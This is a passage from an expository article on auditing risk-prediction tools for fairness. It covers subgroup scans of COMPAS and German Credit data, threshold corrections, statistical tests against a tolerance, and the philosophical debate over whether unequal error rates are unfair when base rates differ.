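The first fault arises when the scan returns a subgroup with below-average risk. The formula would then require the subgroup to have a lower FPR than everyone else, although the IJDI criterion does not require this. The scan corrects the fault by raising the estimated risks of the subgroup's lower-risk members until the subgroup's average matches everyone else's.

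The second fault arises when lambda is large. At a lambda of 5, the expected flag rate would be 179% for people at 60% risk and −21% for people at 20% risk, so the scan replaces these values with 100% and 0%. But capping the highest rates can lower a subgroup's average expected rate and make an acceptable FPR look excessive, so the scan raises the expected rates of the subgroup's other members to compensate.

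Both repairs only raise expected rates, so the process eventually stops. As a side effect of the repairs, the score rose with lambda in some of the simulations by Menghani and colleagues, even though a higher lambda makes the audit more tolerant and should lower the score. They leave this problem for later work.

The last step tests whether chance could explain the subgroup's score. The auditor creates many artificial datasets with no unjustified disparity by redrawing every flag at random from the expected rates, then runs the whole scan on each one and records the highest score. The subgroup found in the real data is statistically significant if its score is higher than 95% of the recorded scores.

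Kearns and colleagues had criticised Bias Scan for considering every possible subgroup, which creates a severe multiple-testing problem and risks overfitting. Repeating the whole search on artificial data largely corrects for multiple testing, because a larger search also produces higher chance scores in the artificial data. Overfitting remains a risk. A significant result suggests an unjustified disparity somewhere near the subgroup, but the exact values that define the subgroup may still reflect noise. An auditor could check this by testing the subgroup on data that the scan has not used.

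### Two simulations

Menghani and colleagues first tested whether the scan applies the tolerance correctly. They kept the attributes of the people in the COMPAS data but gave them invented risks, centred on 51% in one subgroup and 49% for everyone else. They flagged anyone whose risk was above 50%, then widened the range of risks in both groups.

| Risks in the subgroup | Risks of everyone else | Approximate FPR gap | Break-even tolerance |
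|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | 100 points | 50 |
| 48–54% | 46–52% | 33 points | 16.7 |
| 41–61% | 39–59% | 10 points | 5.0 |

Widening the ranges leaves the difference in average risk at about two points but spreads each group further across both sides of the threshold, so the FPR gap shrinks. In 100 runs for each setting, the scan usually found the right subgroup when lambda was below the break-even tolerance and rarely found it when lambda was above. This confirms that the scan follows its formula, but not that the formula identifies discrimination, because the simulated tool used accurate risks and one threshold throughout.

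The second simulation planted a real bias. The researchers used a model fitted to the COMPAS data to give each person a realistic risk, chose a random subgroup defined by age, sex and race, and raised the tool's risk scores for that subgroup alone by one of three amounts. The smallest would turn a 40% risk into a score of 47%, and the largest would turn it into 93%. They also tried lowering the subgroup's threshold by the same amount, which has the same effect on who gets flagged.

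The scan found large shifts most easily. For subtle shifts, intermediate values of lambda worked best because the tolerance then covered most of the gaps explained by risk and left the planted gap as the largest. When lambda was zero, the scan tended to return subgroups with high base rates, whose higher FPRs did not come from the planted bias. The tolerance covered the planted bias too when lambda was large.

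These results barely changed when the scan had to estimate the risks from simulated outcomes. But this was an easy test, because the researchers estimated the risks with a logistic regression, the same type of model that had generated them, whereas a real auditor does not know which type of model is right.

### What the scan found in COMPAS

Menghani and colleagues ran the scan repeatedly on the real COMPAS scores. Each time it found a subgroup, they raised that subgroup's threshold enough to remove the violation and searched again. The following table lists the first three subgroups for false positives, with their scores in brackets. It doesn't show where a subgroup excludes a few small racial categories.

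| Lambda | First subgroup | Second subgroup | Third subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than five prior offences (135.7) | Under 25 (83.3) | Black and Native American, 25 or older, at least one prior offence (47.9) |
| 0.3 | Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American, more than five prior offences (74.5) | Under 25 (47.6) | Black and Native American, 25 or older, one to five prior offences (27.1) |
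| 1 | Black, Hispanic and Native American, more than five prior offences, felony charge (9.2) | Women under 25, felony charge, either no prior offences or more than five (7.5) | Black, five or fewer prior offences (10.4) |
| 3 | None | | |

With no adjustment for risk, the scan mainly finds people with long criminal records and young people, two groups that are rearrested more often than average. Few people would call it discrimination if a risk tool flags defendants with more than five prior offences more often than other defendants. An auditor interested only in protected traits could limit the search to those, as Kearns and colleagues do.

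As lambda rises to 1, the top score falls by more than 90%, and young women appear in the results for the first time. Some other subgroups have an FPR further above average, but young women's risk is close to average, so little of their gap is justified. At the same lambda, the scan for true positives found a similar subgroup, white women under 25, with a score of 4.4. Both results fit the earlier finding that COMPAS overstates women's risk, but they come from the same Broward County records, so they don't independently confirm it.

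The details of the young women's subgroup are less convincing. It includes women with no prior offences and women with more than five, but not those with one to five. There is no obvious reason why COMPAS would treat the middle category differently, so the exclusion may well be noise. Menghani and colleagues describe the subgroups as significant but list only their scores, so readers cannot tell how close each came to the cut-off.

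The scan found nothing when lambda was 3 or 10, so its result depends on the tolerance, as did the result of the simple comparison by race.

In the German Credit data, by contrast, the top score for false positives was still 15.2 at a lambda of 3, down from 53.5 at zero. The top score for true positives hardly changed, going from 37.9 at a lambda of zero to 42.5 at 10. Most of the subgroups consisted of people with little money in their accounts who wanted longer loans. Menghani and colleagues suggest that credit agencies may judge customers by sharp cut-offs, which would turn small differences in risk into large gaps in error rates.

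The dataset contains no risk scores, so the researchers trained one model to act as the tool under audit and a second, of a different type, to estimate the true risks. Some of the apparent unfairness may therefore be disagreement between the two models. With 1,000 people and 24 billion possible subgroups, the scan has many chances to find one where they disagree.

### Three ways to correct a disparity

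The simplest correction uses different thresholds for different groups. Menghani and colleagues converted COMPAS scores into probabilities of rearrest, which turned the usual cut-off of 5 into a threshold of 45%. They then tried other thresholds.

| Threshold, Black defendants | Threshold, everyone else | FPR, Black defendants | FPR, everyone else | TPR, Black defendants | TPR, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
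| 45% | 45% | 44.8% | 22.0% | 72.0% | 49.3% |
| 50% | 45% | 34.3% | 22.0% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| 45% | 40% | 44.8% | 32.5% | 72.0% | 61.0% |
| 50% | 40% | 34.3% | 32.5% | 62.8% | 61.0% |

Changing both thresholds reduces the FPR gap from 22.8 points to 1.8, which leaves little for the scan to find even when lambda is close to zero. In ProPublica's data, this would mean about 190 fewer false positives among Black defendants and about 230 more among everyone else. It would also mean flagging a white defendant with a 42% risk but not a Black defendant with a 47% risk, which may itself count as discrimination under US law.

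Group thresholds can also make a tool less accurate, including for the people it serves worst. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) applied several corrections to predictions based on US census surveys, such as whether a person has a job. Setting thresholds to equalise error rates lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. In 94% of the cases where this correction narrowed a gap by race or by sex, it also widened the gap between combinations of the two or lowered accuracy for the worst-served combination.

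The baseline for that 94% is 55%, which is how often the same pattern appeared when Tomar compared pairs of uncorrected models that differed only in their random starting conditions. Among the few corrected models that stayed within one point of the original accuracy, the pattern appeared 62% of the time, which is too close to 55% to rule out chance. An auditor should therefore rerun an audit several times before attributing a change in one subgroup to the correction.

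Limiting the loss of accuracy may avoid the worst of these drawbacks. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested group thresholds on simulated patients and required the search to keep at least 96% of the model's original accuracy. The thresholds reduced the gap in error rates in all 48 runs, by an average of 28.5 points.

Iterative correction, which Menghani and colleagues used to produce the lists of subgroups above, changes the threshold only for the subgroup that the scan finds. It sets the threshold so that the share of the subgroup above it is no more than the criterion allows, then repeats the scan until it finds no more subgroups. Correcting one subgroup can widen the gap for another, because it lowers the FPR with which the scan compares everyone else. In the COMPAS data at a lambda of 1, the scan's top score rose from 7.5 to 10.4 after the second correction.

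The method can also overshoot when many people share a score. At a lambda of 2, Group A's FPR can be at most 28.9%, but everyone the tool flags in Group A has a risk of exactly 60%. No threshold can flag only some of them, so the corrected tool flags none of them and Group A's FPR falls to zero. Group B then has the higher FPR despite its lower average risk, which violates the criterion at any lambda. The next correction reduces Group B's FPR to zero as well, and the tool no longer flags anyone.

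Randomised thresholds avoid treating groups differently. The tool draws a new threshold for each person from a range around the usual one. If the range runs from 25% to 75%, a person at 51% risk has a 52% chance of being flagged, and a person at 49% risk has a 48% chance. The FPR gap between a group at 51% risk and a group at 49% risk falls from 100 points to four.

The gap equals the chance that a threshold falls between the two groups' risks. This chance is at most the difference in risk divided by the width of the range of thresholds, so the criterion holds for any lambda of at least 1 divided by the width. For example, if the range is 50 percentage points wide, the criterion holds for any lambda of 2 or more. The proof assumes that scores are accurate and that everyone within a group has the same risk. If risks vary within a group and some fall outside the range, the guarantee can fail.

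With random thresholds, two people with the same risk may get different results by chance. Random thresholds can also narrow the gap without helping either group. If thresholds for Groups A and B were drawn uniformly at random between zero and 100%, each person's chance of a flag would equal their risk. The FPR gap would shrink from 22.2 points to 8.9, but only because false positives in Group B would rise from 80 to about 176. Group A would still have about 200, and the tool would miss more people with the outcome in both groups.

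Menghani and colleagues do not recommend adding randomness for these reasons. They point out that some already exists because courts randomly assign defendants to harsher or more lenient judges.

### Testing a gap against a fixed tolerance

An audit with a fixed tolerance also has to allow for chance, because an observed gap of six points does not prove that the true gap exceeds a tolerance of five. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang and colleagues distinguish between testing to certify a violation and testing to screen for one. Certification supports a formal finding against a tool, so the main concern is to avoid false accusations. Missing a real problem is the main concern in screening, which serves as an early warning.

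Both choose between the same two hypotheses:

- The true gap is between zero and the tolerance.
- The true gap is larger than the tolerance.

The auditor certifies a violation only if a lower confidence bound, a value that the true gap probably exceeds, is above the tolerance. In large samples, the 95% bound is roughly the observed gap minus 1.645 standard errors, where a standard error measures how much the estimate varies by chance. If the tolerance is five points, the observed gap is eight points and the standard error is one point, the bound is about 6.4 points, so the auditor certifies a violation. With a standard error of two points, the bound is about 4.7 points, so the auditor does not. If a tool's true gap equals the tolerance, the risk of a false finding is 5%, and the risk is lower for smaller gaps.

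Tang and colleagues calculate the bound with empirical likelihood, a method that reweights the observed data without assuming a particular distribution. In simulations with small samples and skewed data, this method detected more violations than the standard t-test.

Their screening test is more sensitive but produces more false alarms. With the settings they use, it gives a false alarm about 12.6% of the time in large samples when the true gap is exactly at the tolerance, and the rate can be much higher in small samples. They simulated audits of 26 groups with about 38 people each, all exactly at the tolerance. The certification test wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, and the screening test in 90%. When every group exceeded the tolerance by a moderate amount, the certification test detected 29% of the violations and the screening test 59%.

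The screening test is flawed because part of its statistic compares two halves of the same group, which provides no information about how that group differs from others. That part produces false alarms about 5% of the time even when there is no gap. An auditor could get a better trade-off by running the certification test with a 12.6% error rate instead of 5%. According to the paper's large-sample formulas, this would cause as many false alarms as the screening test when the gap equals the tolerance, and fewer when the gap is smaller. It would also detect about 80% of violations that exceed the tolerance by two standard errors, compared with 74% for the screening test.

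### A certificate for COMPAS

Tang and colleagues applied their tests to COMPAS's precision, not its FPR. In ProPublica's original file, precision was 63.0% for Black defendants and 59.1% for white defendants, a gap of 3.8 points with a 90% lower bound of 2.51 points. They therefore certified a violation for a tolerance of one point, at both the 90% and 95% confidence levels, but not for a tolerance of three. Here a violation means that a flag is more often right for Black defendants, which supports Northpointe's side of the dispute and does not address ProPublica's complaint about false positives.

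The certificate is weaker than it appears because the bound of 2.51 points treats the white rate of 59.1% as known exactly, although it comes from only 854 people. Allowing for chance in both groups' rates lowers the 90% bound to about 1.3 points and the 95% bound to about 0.6. With a tolerance of one point, there is then still a violation at the 90% level but no longer at the 95% level.

They also found that, among flagged white women under 25, the rate of new arrests was at least 15.4 percentage points below the overall average for flagged defendants, with 90% confidence. COMPAS flags are therefore much less reliable for these women, which is consistent with the IJDI-Scan results. But these bounds treat each subgroup as if it were the only one tested, and some subgroups are tiny, including one with only 27 people. The paper includes a correction for testing many groups at once, but the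 proof applies only to groups that do not overlap.

### Failing to find a gap

Failing to certify a violation is not the same as showing that the tool is fair. An earlier method from the same research group, presented in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), blurs this distinction by issuing a "certificate of fairness" whenever a test fails to reject the hypothesis that all gaps are zero. This certificate is easier to obtain when the auditor has less data.

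Suppose two groups each have 50 people without the outcome, and the tool wrongly flags 15 in each. The observed gap is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −18 to +18 points, so the data are compatible with a large disparity in either direction. The auditor would need about 650 people without the outcome in each group to narrow the interval to five points either way.

To show that a gap is tolerable, the auditor has to assume it is too large unless the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) tested their own company's product this way in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*. Prior authorisation is a US health insurer's check that a treatment is medically necessary before it agrees to pay. Anterior's system either recommends approval or passes the case to a human reviewer, and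 the audit counted an error whenever the system disagreed with a trained nurse. The company set a tolerance of five percentage points in either direction.

The audit also reported statistical power, the chance that a test detects a gap of a given size if one exists. The company wanted a power of at least 0.80 for a gap of five points.

| Groups compared | Cases | Difference in error rates | 95% interval | Power |
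|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | −0.5 points | −1.74 to 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Younger and older adults | 6,786 | −0.5 points | −1.69 to 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Low and high socioeconomic status | 1,929 | 0.1 points | −2.55 to 2.83 | 0.88 |
| Non-white and white patients | 920 | −0.6 points | −4.82 to 3.68 | 0.51 |

All four observed differences are below one point, but the evidence for race is much weaker. Only 920 of the 7,166 cases included the patient's race, so the audit had only about an even chance of detecting a true gap of five points. The interval still lies within the tolerance, though by less than 0.2 points, so the gap would count as tolerable under the audit's main rule. But when Selvaraj and colleagues controlled for the medical guideline and one other trait, all three versions of the interval crossed the limit, and the lowest bound was −5.79. They judged the result for race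 inconclusive. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many cases, because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

The results for the other traits are more precise, but they depend on a generous tolerance of five percentage points. The system's error rate was about 6%, so a group with an error rate of nearly 11% would still have been within that limit. The audit also combined wrong approvals with unnecessary referrals to a reviewer, so it could not show which kind of error accounted for a difference between groups. If one group had more unnecessary referrals but fewer wrong approvals than another, the two differences could cancel out.

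Roy and colleagues show that an audit quickly loses statistical power as it divides people into smaller groups. They simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases, so their data can be used to study the audit itself but not real hospitals. For each trait, they calculated the smallest gap that the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting, based on the number of people with the disease in the smallest group. With 30 such people, that gap is 33 points. With 300, it would be about 10 points, and detecting a five-point gap would take about 1,300 people.

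The gap in error rates between age groups averaged 11.3 points but was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. An auditor who reported only significance would have concluded that the model had no problem with age. But the smallest age group had only about 30 people with the disease, so the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. The gap between food security groups was 18.5 points and was significant for all 16 diseases, because the smallest group had 123 people with the disease.

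The problem is worst for combinations of traits. Race combined with insurance type had the largest average gap in the study, 70 points, but its smallest group contained about three people with the disease. Roy and colleagues did not test combinations for significance because they had not set a minimum group size in advance, and they do not count these gaps as findings.

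## Does a real difference in risk make the gap fair?

An audit can show that a gap in error rates comes from a difference in risk without settling whether the gap is fair. Philosophers and legal scholars have debated that question since about 2020. They often assume, for the sake of argument, that the data measure base rates correctly, though arrest records may not.

### From an explanation to a verdict

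A common defence of unequal error rates has four premises:

1. The groups really do differ in risk.
2. The tool estimates risk accurately and applies one threshold to everyone.
3. The gap in error rates follows from these two facts.
4. Applying one accurate standard to everyone wrongs nobody.

The argument's first three premises are factual, and they are true of Groups A and B, the invented groups in which each member has either a 60% or a 20% risk. A single threshold of 50% gives Group A a false positive rate of 33.3% and Group B a rate of 11.1%. The conclusion that this gap is fair also depends on a moral premise, that applying one accurate standard to everyone wrongs nobody.

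People who call such a gap fair may mean that the groups' difference in risk explains it, because applying a single threshold to everyone would produce a gap of that size. They may instead mean that the decision-maker is not to blame for the gap, or that it is acceptable, so the decision-maker may keep using the tool.

A decision-maker can be to blame for a gap even when the gap can be explained. The bank that scored applicants by postcode used calibrated scores and a single threshold, and these fully explain its gap. But if it could easily have checked incomes, it was at fault for refusing 500 low-risk members of Group C.

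A decision-maker can also be blameless even though the gap is unacceptable. Suppose a court buys the most accurate tool available, applies it evenly and later finds that the tool leads it to jail innocent members of one group three times as often as innocent members of another. The court did nothing wrong in choosing the tool, but it may have good reason to stop using it.

An agency may be to blame even when there is no gap, for instance if it deliberately holds one group to a harsher standard and the error rates happen to be equal.

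### Long's grading example

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In his main example, a course has two sections of 30 students. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The grader gives 10 Bs in Section 1 and 20 in Section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. So two of the 20 papers that deserve an A in Section 1 wrongly get a B, a false positive rate of 10%, compared with four of the 10 in Section 2, a rate of 40%.

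Filbert, a student in Section 2 who wrongly got a B, complains that the grader was four times as likely to make this mistake in his section. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the grader would have treated the same paper the same way there. Long argues that if a difference between groups gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, then nobody has a valid complaint about it, and so it is not unfair.

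This assumes that the grader used one standard, but the equal success rate of the Bs does not prove that. In Long's figures, an A is correct 90% of the time in Section 1 but 60% in Section 2.

Long applies the same reasoning to a defendant who was detained but would not have reoffended. The defendant might object that innocent Black defendants face a higher risk of detention than innocent white defendants. Long answers that if 80% of people with the defendant's score are rearrested, the risk of a mistake was 20%, whatever the defendant's race.

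Both figures can be correct because they are probabilities given different facts. A flag has a 40% chance of being wrong in either group, but a person without the outcome has a 33% chance of being flagged in Group A and an 11% chance in Group B. Stewart (2024), in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness*, accepts that this kind of difference could give someone who did not reoffend grounds for complaint.

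Long also holds the score fixed while changing the group. That is reasonable for Filbert, whose paper would be the same in either section. But a Black defendant who had grown up white might have had different schooling, a different arrest record and therefore a different score. Long could reply that this objection is about how people get their records, not about the FPR. Even so, the defendant has a reason to prefer being in the other group, which Filbert lacks.

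In a second argument, Long considers a city that gives cash to defendants rated at high risk of rearrest, to help them stay out of trouble. The FPR is again higher for Black defendants, but a false positive now means receiving money. To equalise the rates, the city would have to set a higher threshold for Black defendants and give money to fewer of them. Long concludes that fairness does not always give a reason to equalise FPRs.

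A judge can equalise FPRs only by treating people at the same estimated risk differently, even though equal FPRs may seem fair because they resemble a fair lottery. Suppose a guide knows that 150 people are short enough for a caving trip but has to leave 30 behind. Men and women should then have the same one-in-five chance of missing out. The guide can arrange this because he knows who qualifies, whereas a judge does not know which defendants would stay out of trouble.

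### Hedden's coins

Long's sections have different base rates, but Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a case in which error rates differ even though the base rates are equal. Each person randomly receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes to one of two rooms, also at random. An algorithm uses the label as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. No other method could be expected to do as well, although this one still makes mistakes because the flips are random.

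Room A has 12 people with a 75% chance of heads and eight with a 12.5% chance. Room B has 10 people with a 60% chance and 10 with a 40% chance. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, these are the results:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| TPR | 90% | 60% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
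| Average score, people with heads | 68.75% | 52% |
| Average score, people with tails | 31.25% | 48% |

Hedden lists 11 statistical criteria of fairness, and the algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups. Room A's coins are easier to predict because their chances are further from 50%. Nobody is worse off as a result of the algorithm taking account of their room, so Hedden concludes that none of the other 10 criteria is necessary for fairness.

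The TPRs differ by 30 points and the average scores of people with heads by 16.75, so under the IJDI criterion the gap is justified only if lambda is at least 1.8. With a lambda of 1, an auditor would report an unjustified disparity between two rooms that the algorithm treated identically.

Hedden argues that even if people received payments based on the coin predictions and the results, the algorithm would still not treat anyone worse because of their room. This responds to the possible objection that coin predictions can't be unfair because nothing depends on them.

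### Are people like coins?

Hedden accepts that rooms are unlike races. People have not suffered historical oppression because of their room, and being in a room does not affect how a coin lands. But a single fair case that violates a criterion shows that fairness does not always require it. Hedden concludes only this, and he allows that a violation may still be evidence of unfairness.

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022) argue that the coin case does not cover the most common kind of prediction. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a defendant's risk score usually comes from data about similar people. They argue that a criterion that is unnecessary for predictions based on facts about the individual may be necessary for those based on data about similar people. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they agree that the criteria are not necessary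 for every automated system but say the criteria might be necessary for some of the most widely used ones.

Hedden partly anticipated this. He also imagines a calibrated algorithm that predicts reoffending or loan default from any set of features, with people again assigned to rooms at random. But he assumes that each score is the individual's own probability, which may not be true of a score based on other people's records. Group C's scores, for example, were calibrated but did not reflect differences that income records would have shown.

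Random assignment can easily give two rooms of 20 people very different mixtures of coins, but two rooms of 10,000 would almost certainly have similar mixtures and similar error rates. A large gap between races across a whole county is therefore unlikely to be due to this kind of chance, and it is reasonable to ask what caused it.

Even calibration may not be necessary for fairness. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen points out that people do not usually think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring decisions unfairly biased. He sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently. He also thinks it may sometimes be permissible to equalise error rates when base rates differ.

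### Unequal errors as a reason for suspicion

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) gives error rates more weight, arguing that equal predictive accuracy helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, while fairness mainly concerns how to treat them. How to treat a defendant depends on how the judge weighs the two kinds of mistake. Criminal courts accept many wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction, whereas airport security searches many innocent travellers to avoid missing one terrorist. Weighing the mistakes differently for white people and Black people would be discriminatory.

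Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the FPR to the false negative rate across groups. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool did not flag. In ProPublica's data, the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants (44.8% to 28.0%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23.5% to 47.7%). COMPAS appears to work as if a missed reoffender were the worse mistake for Black defendants and a false alarm were the worse mistake for white defendants.

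But Hellman warns that this appearance is misleading, because the ratio also depends on how risky the people in each group are. In Groups A and B, a single threshold gives ratios of 1.33 and 0.19, which are even further apart. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to investigate, especially if society has mistreated the group. An investigator should check whether the data are accurate and whether the tool compounds an earlier injustice.

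A decision can compound an injustice even if the data are accurate. Suppose prisoners who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend, and a parole board takes this into account. The board's predictions improve, but it keeps some people in prison longer because somebody else wronged them. Hellman thinks this is a reason to hesitate before using such information, though not a decisive one.

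This challenges the premise that one accurate standard wrongs nobody. But an abused prisoner has the same complaint whether or not error rates differ between groups. An auditor who sees unequal ratios may look for such an injustice, but finding it requires evidence about why people's risks differ.

### Base rate tracking

Base rate tracking, a criterion Eva introduced in 2022, requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva 2024) explains that any difference in how groups are treated should be justified by relevant differences between them and proportional to those differences. The IJDI criterion has a similar motivation, but it limits gaps in error rates.

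Groups A and B have base rates of 40% and 28%, so their average scores should differ by 12 points.

| Scores | Average, Group A | Average, Group B | Difference | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 40% | 28% | 12 points | met |
| 10 points too high for Group A only | 50% | 28% | 22 points | violated |
| 10 points too high for everyone | 50% | 38% | 12 points | met |
| Group A's high and low scores swapped | 40% | 28% | 12 points | met |

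The second row shows the fault the criterion is designed to find. The criterion also prohibits differences that are too small, as in Eva's example of a tool that predicts similar reoffending rates for men and women although women reoffend much less often.

The last two rows show its weaknesses. A tool can exaggerate everyone's risk and still pass. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a similar example. A tool can even give Group A's safest members the highest scores and still pass, because swapping the scores of two equally large halves of the group leaves its average unchanged.

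Eva has suggested comparing ratios instead of differences. This would detect the tool that adds 10 points to everyone's score, since Group A's average is then 1.25 times its base rate and Group B's is 1.36 times. But it would not detect a tool that multiplied everyone's score by 1.25.

Any calibrated score meets both versions, because its average in each group equals that group's base rate. Hedden's algorithm passes, so his argument does not count against base rate tracking. The criterion is more useful for tools that meet only a weaker form of calibration, in which a given score corresponds to the same outcome rate in every group, but that rate may differ from the score. COMPAS is one such tool, and *Reevaluating COMPAS* finds that it departs from base rate tracking. COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, so the result of any such test depends partly on how the researcher converts them into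 probabilities.

Stewart and colleagues prove that base rate tracking conflicts with equal error rates when error rates are measured by average scores. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it, and suppose both are the same in Groups A and B. A group's average score is then x + base rate × (y − x), so the two groups' averages differ by 12 points × (y − x). Base rate tracking requires a difference of 12 points, so y − x must equal 1. Scores range from 0 to 1, so x must be 0 and y must be 1, which is perfect prediction. The ratio version leads to the same conflict.

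Base rate tracking also cannot determine whether a gap in flags is fair, because it applies only to scores. If everyone in one group has a 51% risk and everyone in the other has a 49% risk, accurate scores meet the criterion exactly, yet a threshold of 50% flags everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

### What equal error rates cost

Treating people at the same risk differently to equalise error rates makes a tool's decisions less effective. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated the effect of a related requirement, equal detention rates, in Broward County, compared with a rule that detained the same number of people but considered only public safety. Under equal detention rates, 17% of the people detained would be lower-risk defendants whom the safety rule would have released, and violent crime by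 released defendants would be 9% higher.

Groups A and B can illustrate the loss from requiring equal error rates, which those figures don't measure. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rule with equal FPRs and TPRs is the partly random one described earlier. It leaves some Group A members with a 60% risk unflagged and flags some Group B members with a 20% risk.

| | One threshold | Equal error rates |
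|---|---|---|
| Group A, wrongly flagged | 200 | 133 |
| Group A, missed | 100 | 200 |
| Group B, wrongly flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Group B, missed | 160 | 140 |
| Total mistakes | 540 | 633 |

Mistakes rise in both groups, from 300 to 333 in Group A and from 240 to 300 in Group B. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) shows more generally that stricter limits on gaps between groups can leave both groups worse off. Always preferring the tool with the smaller gap therefore conflicts with the Pareto principle, which favours any change that benefits someone and harms nobody.

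Whether Group A is worse off depends on who suffers from each mistake. In medical screening, a missed case harms the patient, so it makes sense to add missed cases to false alarms. In bail decisions, 67 innocent members of Group A would avoid a wrongful flag, while the 100 additional missed cases would harm victims who may not belong to Group A. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of fairness reflect decision-makers' interests, such as profit. He proposes studying how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups.

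### The burden on innocent people

Critics of a single threshold reply that it makes innocent members of a higher-risk group bear the consequences of other people's conduct. The tool flags 200 people without the outcome in Group A because it cannot use the available information to tell them apart from 300 people with it. The same happens to innocent people at 60% risk in Group B, so the burden depends on a person's risk score and not directly on their group. But a third of Group A's innocent members have a 60% risk score, compared with a ninth of Group B's.

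Long accepts that this concentration can matter. If a community already has many needless detentions, each additional one may do more damage there. That greater harm would justify a higher threshold for the community's members, but an agency would need evidence of it.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whose argument Hellman discusses, would instead ask whether a tool does a racial minority as a whole more good than harm. In much violent crime the victim and the offender are the same race, so detention may protect other members of the group. Hellman rejects the idea that a benefit to some members of a group can make up for unfairness to others. In one of her examples, a test wrongly gives a C to 22 of 38 well-prepared men but only 6 of 66 well-prepared women. Unskilled men who never took the test may benefit, because they face less competition for jobs that mostly employ men. Hellman argues that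 this does not make the test fair to the men who took it.

The comparison with bail is imperfect because the unskilled men benefit from the test's mistakes, whereas detention protects people when the prediction is correct. But wrongful detentions prevent no crime, so the people wrongly detained lose their freedom for protection that comes from detaining others.

An agency can reduce that harm without setting separate thresholds. Hellman supports a proposal by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson to respond to high risk with services and opportunities instead of detention, which would make a false positive much less harmful. Hellman considers better prediction the most promising remedy. Suppose new information split the people at 60% risk in each group into two equal halves, one at 90% risk and the other at 30%. With the threshold still at 50%, the FPRs would fall to 4.2% in Group A and 1.4% in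 Group B, and the gap would shrink from 22 points to under three. Total mistakes would fall from 540 to 400, although missed cases would rise from 260 to 365.

Hedden also prefers, where possible, to reduce the harm by changing something other than the algorithm. He compares the problem to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers most. A city could keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners. But a company that sells risk scores cannot reform bail or change the tax system, and a local court may be unable to do so either. Hedden accepts that there may be good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm if nobody can reduce the harm another way.

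## When recorded base rates carry earlier discrimination

Adjusting for base rates makes sense only if the records show how often people in each group do what the tool should predict. Arrest records may not show this. If police catch a larger share of one group's offenders, that group will look riskier than it is, and the adjustment will make a gap that the police created look justified.

### Equal offending, unequal arrests

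Suppose Groups D and E each have 1,000 members, of whom 400 reoffend. Police rearrest 75% of the reoffenders in Group D but only 50% of those in Group E. The records contain nothing that distinguishes one member of a group from another, so an auditor estimates each person's risk as their group's recorded base rate. A tool randomly flags 350 members of Group D and 150 of Group E.

| | Group D | Group E |
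|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| People with a new arrest | 300 | 200 |
| Recorded base rate | 30% | 20% |
| FPR, judged by arrests | 35% | 15% |
| FPR, judged by offences | 35% | 15% |

The recorded risks differ by 10 points, so with a lambda of 2 the IJDI criterion allows a 20-point gap in FPR. The tool wrongly flags 210 of the 600 people in Group D who did not reoffend (35%) and 90 of 600 in Group E (15%), so it passes. But the two groups offend equally often, and their recorded risks differ only because of unequal enforcement. With the correct risks, the criterion would not allow Group D a higher FPR at all.

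Other checks would miss the problem too. The scores of 30% and 20% match the arrest rates, so they appear calibrated. Nobody in Group D has the same estimated risk as anybody in Group E, so the two groups can't be compared at equal risk.

A fixed limit of five points ignores base rates, so this tool would fail it. But bad records can also mislead an auditor who uses a fixed limit. A perfect tool would flag exactly the 400 offenders in each group, but the offenders whom police missed would be recorded as false positives. They make up 100 of the 700 people without a new arrest in Group D (14%) and 200 of the 800 in Group E (25%), so the perfect tool would exceed the five-point limit. If the auditor still estimated the risks as 30% and 20%, the tool would also fail the IJDI criterion at every value of lambda, because Group E has the higher FPR despite its lower recorded risk.

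Researchers call this fault "label bias", where the "label" is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) uses the term "target variable bias" for recording errors that differ between groups.

### Health spending instead of health need

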